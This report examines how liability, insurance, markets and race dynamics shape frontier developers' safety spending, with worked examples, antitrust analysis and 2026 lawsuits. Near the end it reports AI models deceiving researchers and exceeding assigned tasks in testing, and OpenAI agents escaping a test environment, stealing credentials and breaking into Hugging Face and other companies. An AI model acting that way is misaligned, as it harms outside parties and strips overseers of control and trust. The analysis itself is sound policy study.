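# Incentives for AI Safety: Liability, Insurance, Market Rewards and Their Cost to Innovation

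## What decides how much a developer spends on safety?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide how much money, staff time and computing power to spend on making those models safe. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, watching for misuse after release, and sometimes holding a product back. Law and markets affect how much developers spend on this work, because a developer has more reason to prevent an accident if it expects to pay for the harm or lose customers. Proposals to strengthen this incentive include stricter liability (the legal duty to pay for harm), compulsory insurance, rewards for safer companies and direct safety rules. Critics reply that such measures also raise the cost of building useful systems and can drive out all but the few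 companies able to afford them.

There are few figures on how much developers spend on safety. Anthropic published some in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This figure covers only one week at one company, and it isn't enough to judge whether 6% is too little or too much. That depends on what harm a little more spending would have prevented, and on who would have suffered it.

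### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that problems arise when prices do not fully capture costs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a car with a faulty safety system. The fault endangers both the car's buyers and pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase and no way to pay the manufacturer for a better system. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore spend too little on protecting pedestrians.

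Internalising an externality means making the party that causes a cost to others bear that cost. Liability does this after harm occurs, through damages, the money a court orders the responsible party to pay. Compensatory damages cover the victim's actual loss, and courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter.

Making a company bear the cost of accidents does not mean making it prevent all of them. A well-known statement of this limit comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a New York pier with five other barges after men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*, and it sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

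In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. He weighed three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the injury L that follows if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault if B is less than P × L, a test lawyers now call the Hand formula. Hand put no numbers into it. He required only that an attendant be on board during daylight working hours, unless there was some excuse, and the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. But the barge, Hand wrote, "must not be the bargee's prison". Precautions are a burden too, and past a certain point that burden is greater than the losses they prevent.

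### The precaution test

Hand's formula is a question for a court, which weighs everybody's losses alike. A developer that cares only about its own costs asks a narrower question, namely how much of the harm will come back to it. It takes a precaution when

B < s × Δp × H

B is what the precaution costs the developer, including any revenue lost by releasing later, which may be the largest part of B in a race with rivals. H is the size of the harm. Δp is how much the precaution lowers the probability of that harm, which is usually less than the whole probability because most precautions leave some risk. The remaining term, s, is the share of the harm that the developer bears, whether through damages, lost customers or any other route.

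Suppose a developer could spend $40 million on extra testing and security before a release, cutting the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.4%. That reduction of 0.6 percentage points would save society $60 million on average (0.6% of $10 billion), so the precaution is worth its $40 million cost.

If s = 1, the developer bears the whole harm, compares the precaution's $40 million cost with its $60 million benefit, and goes ahead. If s = 0.5, the precaution saves the developer only $30 million, so it declines. The break-even share is two thirds. If s = 2, the developer would pay for twice the harm it does. It still goes ahead, but it would also pay up to $120 million for the same reduction in risk. At $100 million, it would be spending $40 million more than the precaution is worth to everyone together.

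A stronger incentive raises s, and a weaker one lowers it. An incentive is too strong when it leads the developer to take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent, which in this simple setting happens once s passes 1. A high price alone doesn't make a precaution excessive, since one costing $59 million would still pass at s = 1. The setting ignores that developers also fail to capture part of the benefit of what they build, which is one reason to doubt that s = 1 is always the right target.

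The arithmetic also assumes that the developer values a small chance of a large loss at its average, and that it has the odds roughly right. The second assumption is less likely to hold for AI. If the developer in the example believed that the extra work would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.8%, it would expect to save $20 million and would refuse to spend the $40 million, even at s = 1. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, includes optimism and overconfidence among the distortions that push care away from its efficient level. Making a company pay in full gives it a reason to look for a better estimate, but does not itself correct a wrong one.

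Real precautions also come in degrees. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2002) gives an example with three levels of care and an accident that does 100 units of harm. The probability of the accident is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care and 8% with high care. The last three columns below use his figures to show what the injurer pays in total, for care and for its share of the expected harm, when that share is one half, one and two.

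| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total if s = 0.5 | Total if s = 1 | Total if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | **7.5** | 15 | 30 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | 8 | **13** | 23 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 | **22** |

The column for s = 1 is also the total cost to society, which is lowest, at 13, with moderate care. Going from moderate to high care would prevent more accidents, but it costs 3 to avoid 2 in harm. An injurer who bears half the harm takes no care, which raises the total to 15, while one who bears double the harm takes high care, which raises it to 14. Too little liability is therefore the more costly mistake in this example, but other numbers could reverse that order.

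### How the law sets the share

American accident law relies mostly on negligence, which makes an injurer liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes injurers liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, and courts apply it mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

In Shavell's example both rules lead to moderate care, but for different reasons. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for every accident and so chooses the level of care with the lowest total cost in the table. Under negligence, suppose the court treats moderate care as reasonable. An injurer who takes no care then expects to pay 15, one who takes moderate care pays only 3, the cost of the care itself, and one who takes high care pays 6. Having spent 3, the injurer owes nothing for any accident that follows and has no reason to spend more.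 In the precaution test, s therefore drops to zero once the developer has done what the court requires, which is why a single value of s fits strict liability better than negligence.

Under negligence, the injurer can therefore still choose moderate care when damages are set wrong. If the award is halved, the careless injurer faces 7.5, which is still more than the 3 the careful injurer pays. If it is doubled, the careless injurer faces 30 and the careful one still pays 3. But this result depends on a court that can observe how careful the injurer was and work out how careful it should have been, whereas under strict liability the court needs only to measure the harm. Courts also make mistakes. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that an injurer who fears being wrongly found negligent may take excessive care, and that damages above the harm can then have the same effect.

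Whichever rule applies, an injurer sometimes escapes paying. Victims may not know what hurt them, may be unable to prove it, or may find that suing costs more than they would win. If a liable injurer has to pay with probability q, compensatory damages make its expected payment only q times the harm. Shavell proposes multiplying the award by 1/q. Suppose the developer with the $40 million precaution faces strict liability, and victims manage to hold it liable half the time. With ordinary damages, s is 0.5 and the developer skips the precaution. Doubling the damages brings s back to 1. If the developer never escaped liability, doubled damages would put s at 2.

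A damages award can exceed the loss in the case before the court without being excessive. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Existing American law puts much more weight on how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages punish the right people when the defendant is a corporation, since shareholders and customers often pay while the culpable employees do not. Multiplying damages also doesn't help against a developer that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award.

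Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. How much it reduces care depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $10 billion harm and can check whether the developer has taken the $40 million precaution. A fair premium is $100 million without the precaution and $40 million with it, so the developer saves $60 million on its premium by spending $40 million, the same incentive it would have without insurance. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, so the developer saves nothing by taking the precaution. Shavell notes that insurers that cannot observe care therefore tend to sell partial cover, so that the policyholder keeps some of the risk. An expected government bailout can also weaken care, which Trout calls charity hazard.

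### Sources of the incentive

Courts are only one of the routes by which harm comes back to a developer. The main sources of incentive are these:

- Lawsuits: victims can make a developer pay after a harm has happened.
- Insurance: an insurer can charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it.
- Buyers: business customers bear safety-related costs, so a provider can charge more for a safer model, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sets out.
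- Investors: a disaster would cost them money, but so would falling behind, and industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.
- Reputation: a risky release can damage users' trust, a long-term counterweight to competitive pressure according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025).
- Staff: researchers with scarce skills can refuse work they think reckless, or leave.
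- Rules: a government can require a precaution and penalise a developer that omits it.
- The founders' own convictions: people who run a company may mind harming strangers even when it costs them nothing.

Even without liability, buyers who know the risks can give firms a strong incentive to take care, as another of Shavell's examples shows. A firm can make a product for 10 with no care, leaving its customers an expected accident loss of 9, or it can spend 2 more on care and cut that loss to 3. Informed customers see a full price of 19 for the careless product (10 plus 9) and 15 for the careful one (12 plus 3), so the careless firm loses its business. But if customers cannot tell one firm's risk from another's, no firm can charge more for being careful, and none will spend the extra 2. Business customers, who buy often and in quantity, tend to be better informed than households.

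None of this protects third parties, meaning people harmed by an AI system they did not make, buy or use. The prices customers compare do not include bystanders' losses. Trout therefore expects market forces to do a fair amount to prevent accidents that hurt a product's own users, but much less to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders. How much of the harm to outsiders a developer takes into account depends mainly on the law, rules and its own conscience, and partly on concern for its reputation.

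### Market failure in AI safety

Economists call it a market failure when private incentives lead away from the outcome that would be best for everyone together. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI and finds that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between what companies have reason to do about AI risks and what would be best for society. The report reviews the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and makes no specific policy recommendations.

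Their reasons fit the precaution test closely. Some harms from AI are spread so widely that each victim loses too little to complain effectively, some appear late, and some are hard to trace to their source. All of these lower s, as does the fact that many harms fall on third parties. Their example is an AI system that someone uses to create sexual images of a person without consent. The victim bears the psychological and social harm, which the product's development cost does not include. Competition raises B, on the other side of the inequality, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Governments may face the same trade-off when they fear that other countries will not slow down with them.

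Most of the evidence is inference from economic theory and from other industries. The 2025 edition reported that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* is itself a theoretical model, though its main result is more encouraging than the general argument. It finds that competition among the businesses that build on a provider's model generally leads to more investment in safety. The simplest theory also doesn't match what developers do. In Shavell's example, an injurer who bears none of the harm takes no care, but Anthropic devotes computing power to safety, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Something is keeping s above zero, though some safety work also makes a model more useful and would be worth doing anyway. Bengio and colleagues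 found limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of voluntary measures.

The theory gives good reason to expect s to fall below 1 for harms to strangers, especially large or untraceable harms, but no estimate of how far below.

The law is also uncertain. AI companies are already subject to tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence), contract law and criminal law, and victims can seek compensation. But Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether these frameworks suit general-purpose AI. A victim may struggle to connect an injury to a particular design choice, especially since companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. The model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the deployer (the business or person that put it to use) and the user may also share responsibility, which is even harder to divide when AI agents act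 with little human oversight. A developer has trouble estimating s even roughly, because it does not know which of these parties a court would order to pay.

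## Does competition between developers punish caution?

The revenue a developer loses by delaying a release depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. It may lose customers, investors and researchers to them if they carry on, but it keeps its market position if they also stop to test. A developer can therefore want more caution across the industry without wanting to be cautious alone.

### Two developers and one test

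Suppose two developers are equally likely to build the leading model. First place is worth $100 billion and second place nothing. Each can run extra safety tests before release. If only one developer tests, its chance of coming first falls from 50% to 40%, which costs it $10 billion on average. The tests also save it $2 billion in expected losses from accidents. If both test, each keeps its 50% chance. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how each developer fares compared with a world in which neither tests, leaving out the price of the tests. X's result comes first in each pair.

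| | Y tests | Y does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **X tests** | +2, +2 | −8, +10 |
| **X does not test** | +10, −8 | 0, 0 |

X does better by skipping the tests whether Y tests ($10 billion against $2 billion) or skips them ($0 against −$8 billion). Y faces the same choice, so neither tests and each ends up $2 billion worse off than if both had tested, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

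The developer that tests alone loses the $10 billion, but society does not, because the rival gains the same amount. Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes may therefore not be enough to make it test. With liability alone, it tests only if testing saves it more than $10 billion. If the tests prevent only $2 billion of expected harm, s, the share of the harm that the developer bears, would have to exceed 5. A developer that had to pay more than five times the harm it caused would also take many precautions that cost more than they are worth. But if the tests prevent $20 billion of expected harm, and the developer saves only $2 billion because it bears a tenth of that harm, raising s to just above one half would be enough.

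If a rule makes both developers test, neither loses position to the other. Each keeps its 50% chance and gains $2 billion. The rule needs enforcing, because a developer that skips the tests while its rival obeys is still $8 billion better off. The expected penalty has to exceed that $8 billion, unless a regulator can block the release of an untested model. The rule must also cover every serious competitor, or a developer outside it, in China for example, gains ground on both.

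### The race model

With more than two competitors, the pressure depends on how many there are, how close they are in the race and what they know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of such a race.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. When µ is large, capability therefore matters much more to winning than reducing safety does. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, there is a disaster.

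Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. The n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than seeing a rival win, is worth e times the safety level, because the prize exists only if the AI works. On the other side, the team has added ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would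 have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

safety level × e / µ = 1 / n, so safety level = µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, where n is the number of teams, every team chooses complete safety. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead. Suppose it leads the runner-up by 0.3 and e = 1. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level 0.3 below the leader's. Losing is worth nothing to the runner-up, so it will overtake whenever doing so leaves it any chance of success. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.3. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead is dangerous.

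There is also a middle case in which each team knows only its own capability. Here the weaker teams take the risks, to make up for their weakness. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas for all three cases gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

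More competitors make the race more dangerous in every row. More information also makes it more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Frontier developers release models that anyone can compare, so the bottom row is probably closest to their situation. Competition lowers safety even though every team loses everything if the winner causes a disaster.

### How fragile the result is

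Some of these conclusions depend on the values assumed in the model. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, capability matters a great deal (µ = 5) and enmity is moderate (e = 0.5). Going from two teams to five then lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the winner is less likely to be weak when five teams compete. Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages show the direction of the effect under the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

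The assumption of a single race with one finish matters more. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out that AI development may be a race without an end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead, and that being first may not be worth much. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that this advantage often outweighs the leader's. If speed is worth less, companies have less to gain from skimping on safety.

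The model also leaves out courts, regulators, and customers who might prefer a safer product. Drug companies race to market too, but they do not generally compete by cutting safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of safety failures. If so, the extent to which competition erodes safety depends on the incentives companies face.

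### When cooperation pays

Developers may also have reasons to cooperate, meaning that each maintains an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield compare what a developer expects from cooperating with what it expects from defecting, given the probability that its rival cooperates. Cooperation becomes more attractive to a developer as that probability rises, as joint caution brings greater benefits, and as the developer loses less by being cautious alone. It also becomes more attractive when the developer would gain less by taking advantage of a cautious rival, or when a race without caution would be worse for everybody.

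In the two-developer example, testing leaves a developer $8 billion worse off whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to test even if it fully trusts its rival to do so. That could change only if the payoffs were different or the developers competed more than once.

Suppose the two developers face the same choice with every new generation of models, and each keeps testing until the other skips the tests. Each earns $2 billion a round while both test. A developer that skips the tests earns $10 billion once and nothing afterwards, because its rival stops testing too. Continuing to test is therefore more profitable if the developers expect more than five rounds on average, counting the present one, which is equivalent to a chance above 80% after each round that another will follow.

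This is a modest requirement for an industry that releases models every few months, but each developer has to be able to see whether the other really tested, and to believe that no decisive round is close. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* warns that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single game. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He gives this speedup as one of two reasons to slow down, and it is also a reason to expect cooperation to get harder.

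Companies in other industries have policed each other, though not always well. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. It has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggest that one reason may be that the institute works with a government regulator able to impose meaningful sanctions.

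### Anthropic's pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

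Anthropic's explanation fits the race model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

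But Anthropic also concedes in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the commitment before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. Competition was a large part of the explanation, but Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons when it announced the change. It said that its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, and that the political climate was hostile to regulation.

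Some events under the old policy contradict the most pessimistic version of the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first framework. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls reasonable cost, and has kept them. Its current policy includes commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. This is close to the strategy that sustains cooperation in the repeated version of the example.

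The race model can't show whether Anthropic's explanation is sincere, because a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma and a company using its rivals as an excuse would both drop the promise. A costly step that a developer takes alone would be better evidence. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The rest of his plan, including limits on the pace of progress, depends on other companies and governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely but observes that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would therefore benefit Anthropic.

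### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, however, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

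A developer in the two-developer example would have released it. OpenAI's choice was easier for at least two reasons. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it probably lost little ground to competitors. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. The decision is good evidence that a leading developer will hold back a model whose faults its own customers would notice, but weaker evidence that it will do so when the danger falls mainly on outsiders, such as when a model could help someone build a weapon.

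In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So developers do sometimes stop alone, at least briefly and after an accident.

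### Promises without penalties

The day after OpenAI confirmed its decision, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a set of safety commitments at the White House. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the four-point document centres on internal controls and independent audits. The signatories wrote that safety is up to each company, which should also earn the trust of its customers and the public. The commitments are voluntary, though President Trump called them "morally binding". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, wanted government input so that such promises "are not just empty declarations".

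In the two-developer example, a developer still gains $8 billion by breaking a promise that carries no penalty. Audits could still help if rivals see the results, because cooperation over many rounds depends on each developer knowing what the others did. Audits would help less if each company chose its own auditor and kept the findings private.

### Antitrust limits on agreements

Developers that fear slowing down alone could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law exists partly to protect competition between companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

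Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach lawyers call the rule of reason. But courts ordinarily condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause would be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, which looks a lot like a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, works through how the legal risk depends on the design:

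- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little antitrust concern, because there is no agreement, but it leaves every developer exposed to its rivals.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses. This is easier to defend, though one developer's failed test still holds back another's product.
- The developers sign a formal pact to pause. This carries the greatest risk.

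For a pause to hold, developers need firm commitments, checks on compliance and consequences for cheating, but all of these help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A safety defence might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead accepts that a court might treat AI more leniently, since the possible harms are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

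The first such lawsuit came on 18 September 2026. Six days earlier, Amodei had published his essay, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it. Four subscribers to AI chatbots sued the four companies, alleging an illegal deal to slow down that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing its own work for safety. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that an essay and some public replies amounted to an agreement, which is harder than showing that four executives held similar views.

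The companies disagree about the legal obstacle. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed a federal framework but replied that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman is right about work that each company can do alone, such as testing its own models or admitting evaluators, but a binding promise to hold back if others do the same may need an exemption or new legislation.

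Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption, which could be used to hide ordinary collusion. He suggests that federal antitrust agencies publish guidance on which safety arrangements the rule of reason would cover. Congress could go further and require developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy, and no developer would have to rely on its rivals' promises. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

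## Who pays today when an AI system causes harm?

No federal law requires a frontier developer to stop when its models become dangerous, so American developers face legal pressure mainly from ordinary accident law. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials would rather rely on accident law than write new rules. Accident law works only after harm has occurred, and only if victims can win their cases, which can currently fail in many ways.

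### What a claimant has to prove

Most American accident law is state law, so the details vary, but a negligence claim has the same four parts in every state. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind for which courts award damages.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a hospital's computers. The hospital cancels a week of surgeries, and a patient becomes seriously ill while waiting. One company trained the model and another built the agent on top of it. The patient and the hospital both sue the company that trained the model.

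**Duty.** A company that creates a risk of physical injury generally owes reasonable care to anyone it could foreseeably injure, which helps the patient. But nobody has a general duty to protect people from a stranger's crimes, and the developer will argue that the criminal created the risk. The hospital is in a worse position because it lost only income. Courts mostly refuse to compensate this "purely economic loss" in negligence cases, because one accident can cause such losses to an almost unlimited number of people. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles suburb.

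To prove breach, the claimant has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Doctors and engineers have long-established professional standards, but frontier developers are still working out how to test and guard their models, so expert witnesses can honestly disagree about what was reasonable. A developer can't escape liability just by showing that its rivals were no more careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand's court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

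To prove causation, the patient must show that the attack would probably have failed if the developer had taken the precaution. The developer can reply that the criminal would have used another model, perhaps one that anyone can download. It can also argue that it is not responsible for someone else's deliberate crime. That argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and developers' own safety frameworks describe the misuse they expect. If several companies are involved, each can blame the others, and in many states each pays only for its own share of the fault. If the company that built the agent is bankrupt, the patient may never recover its share.

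**Damage.** The patient's illness clearly counts. Fear, wasted time and lost privacy often don't, or are worth too little to justify a lawsuit.

If a claimant has a 70% chance of succeeding on each of the four parts, and the chances are independent, the claimant wins only 24% of the time. The developer's expected payment is then about a quarter of the harm, and even less when some victims never sue.

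### Contract terms and Section 230

Unlike the patient, the developer's customers have agreed to its terms of use. Such terms commonly limit what the company owes and send disputes to private arbitration, one customer at a time, which can make a small claim not worth bringing. The law firm Alston & Bird describes one case, *Woodard v. OpenAI*, in which consumers and businesses sued OpenAI and the data company Mixpanel after a November 2025 cyberattack on Mixpanel. OpenAI asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration. These terms protect a company less reliably when somebody has died or the customer is a child, since minors can usually cancel their contracts.

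Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provides, which is why social networks rarely pay damages for what their users post. But a chatbot composes its own answers, and under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as a provider of it. Section 230 therefore seems unlikely to cover most chatbot output, though it may be more likely to apply when a model only repeats a web page. Developers can also argue that the First Amendment protects the output as speech.

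### When software counts as a product

Claimants can also sue under product liability law, which makes a company that sells a defective product liable to anyone the defect injures, including bystanders. The company usually can't use a contract to avoid paying for physical injuries. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings.

Product liability claims about a design often resemble negligence claims, despite product liability's reputation for being strict. In many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. California's rule is easier for claimants, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

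All this applies only to products, which traditionally means physical goods, not services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable because the product was the printed book, not the information in it. But the court suggested that software might be different if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

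A chatbot resembles both a book and software. Its developer sells the same system to millions of people, as a manufacturer does, but customers receive words, as they do from a book. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a system can also keep changing after its release, so a court may have no fixed design to judge. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the main question by classifying AI systems as products.

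### The chatbot cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on whether AI is a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. That October, she sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, alleging that the app was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings and protections for children.

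In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. According to UIC Law Library, the court held that the app could be a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so the ruling was never tested at trial or on appeal. It doesn't bind other courts.

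In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI rushed out a version designed to keep users engaged. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November. It raised several of the obstacles described above, arguing that the boy had misused ChatGPT and broken the terms of use, and that Section 230 barred the claims.

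Seven more suits followed in November 2025, all filed against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides. The next month, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Adams's son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. Because Adams was a third party, the case raises the question of what a developer owes to people its users harm.

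These claims are easier to make than most claims of harm from AI would be, because the injury is a death, the defendant is easy to identify, and saved conversations record much of what happened. The settlements show that such claims can cost a developer money, but not how often they would succeed at trial.

### When developers' own agents caused the harm

In several incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems while the company was testing or training them, so there was no user to blame. The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned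 it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI's agents stole credentials and reached parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service, according to a lawsuit described in ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. The agents had also hijacked Hugging Face user accounts as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), and OpenAI found that they had breached four other services.

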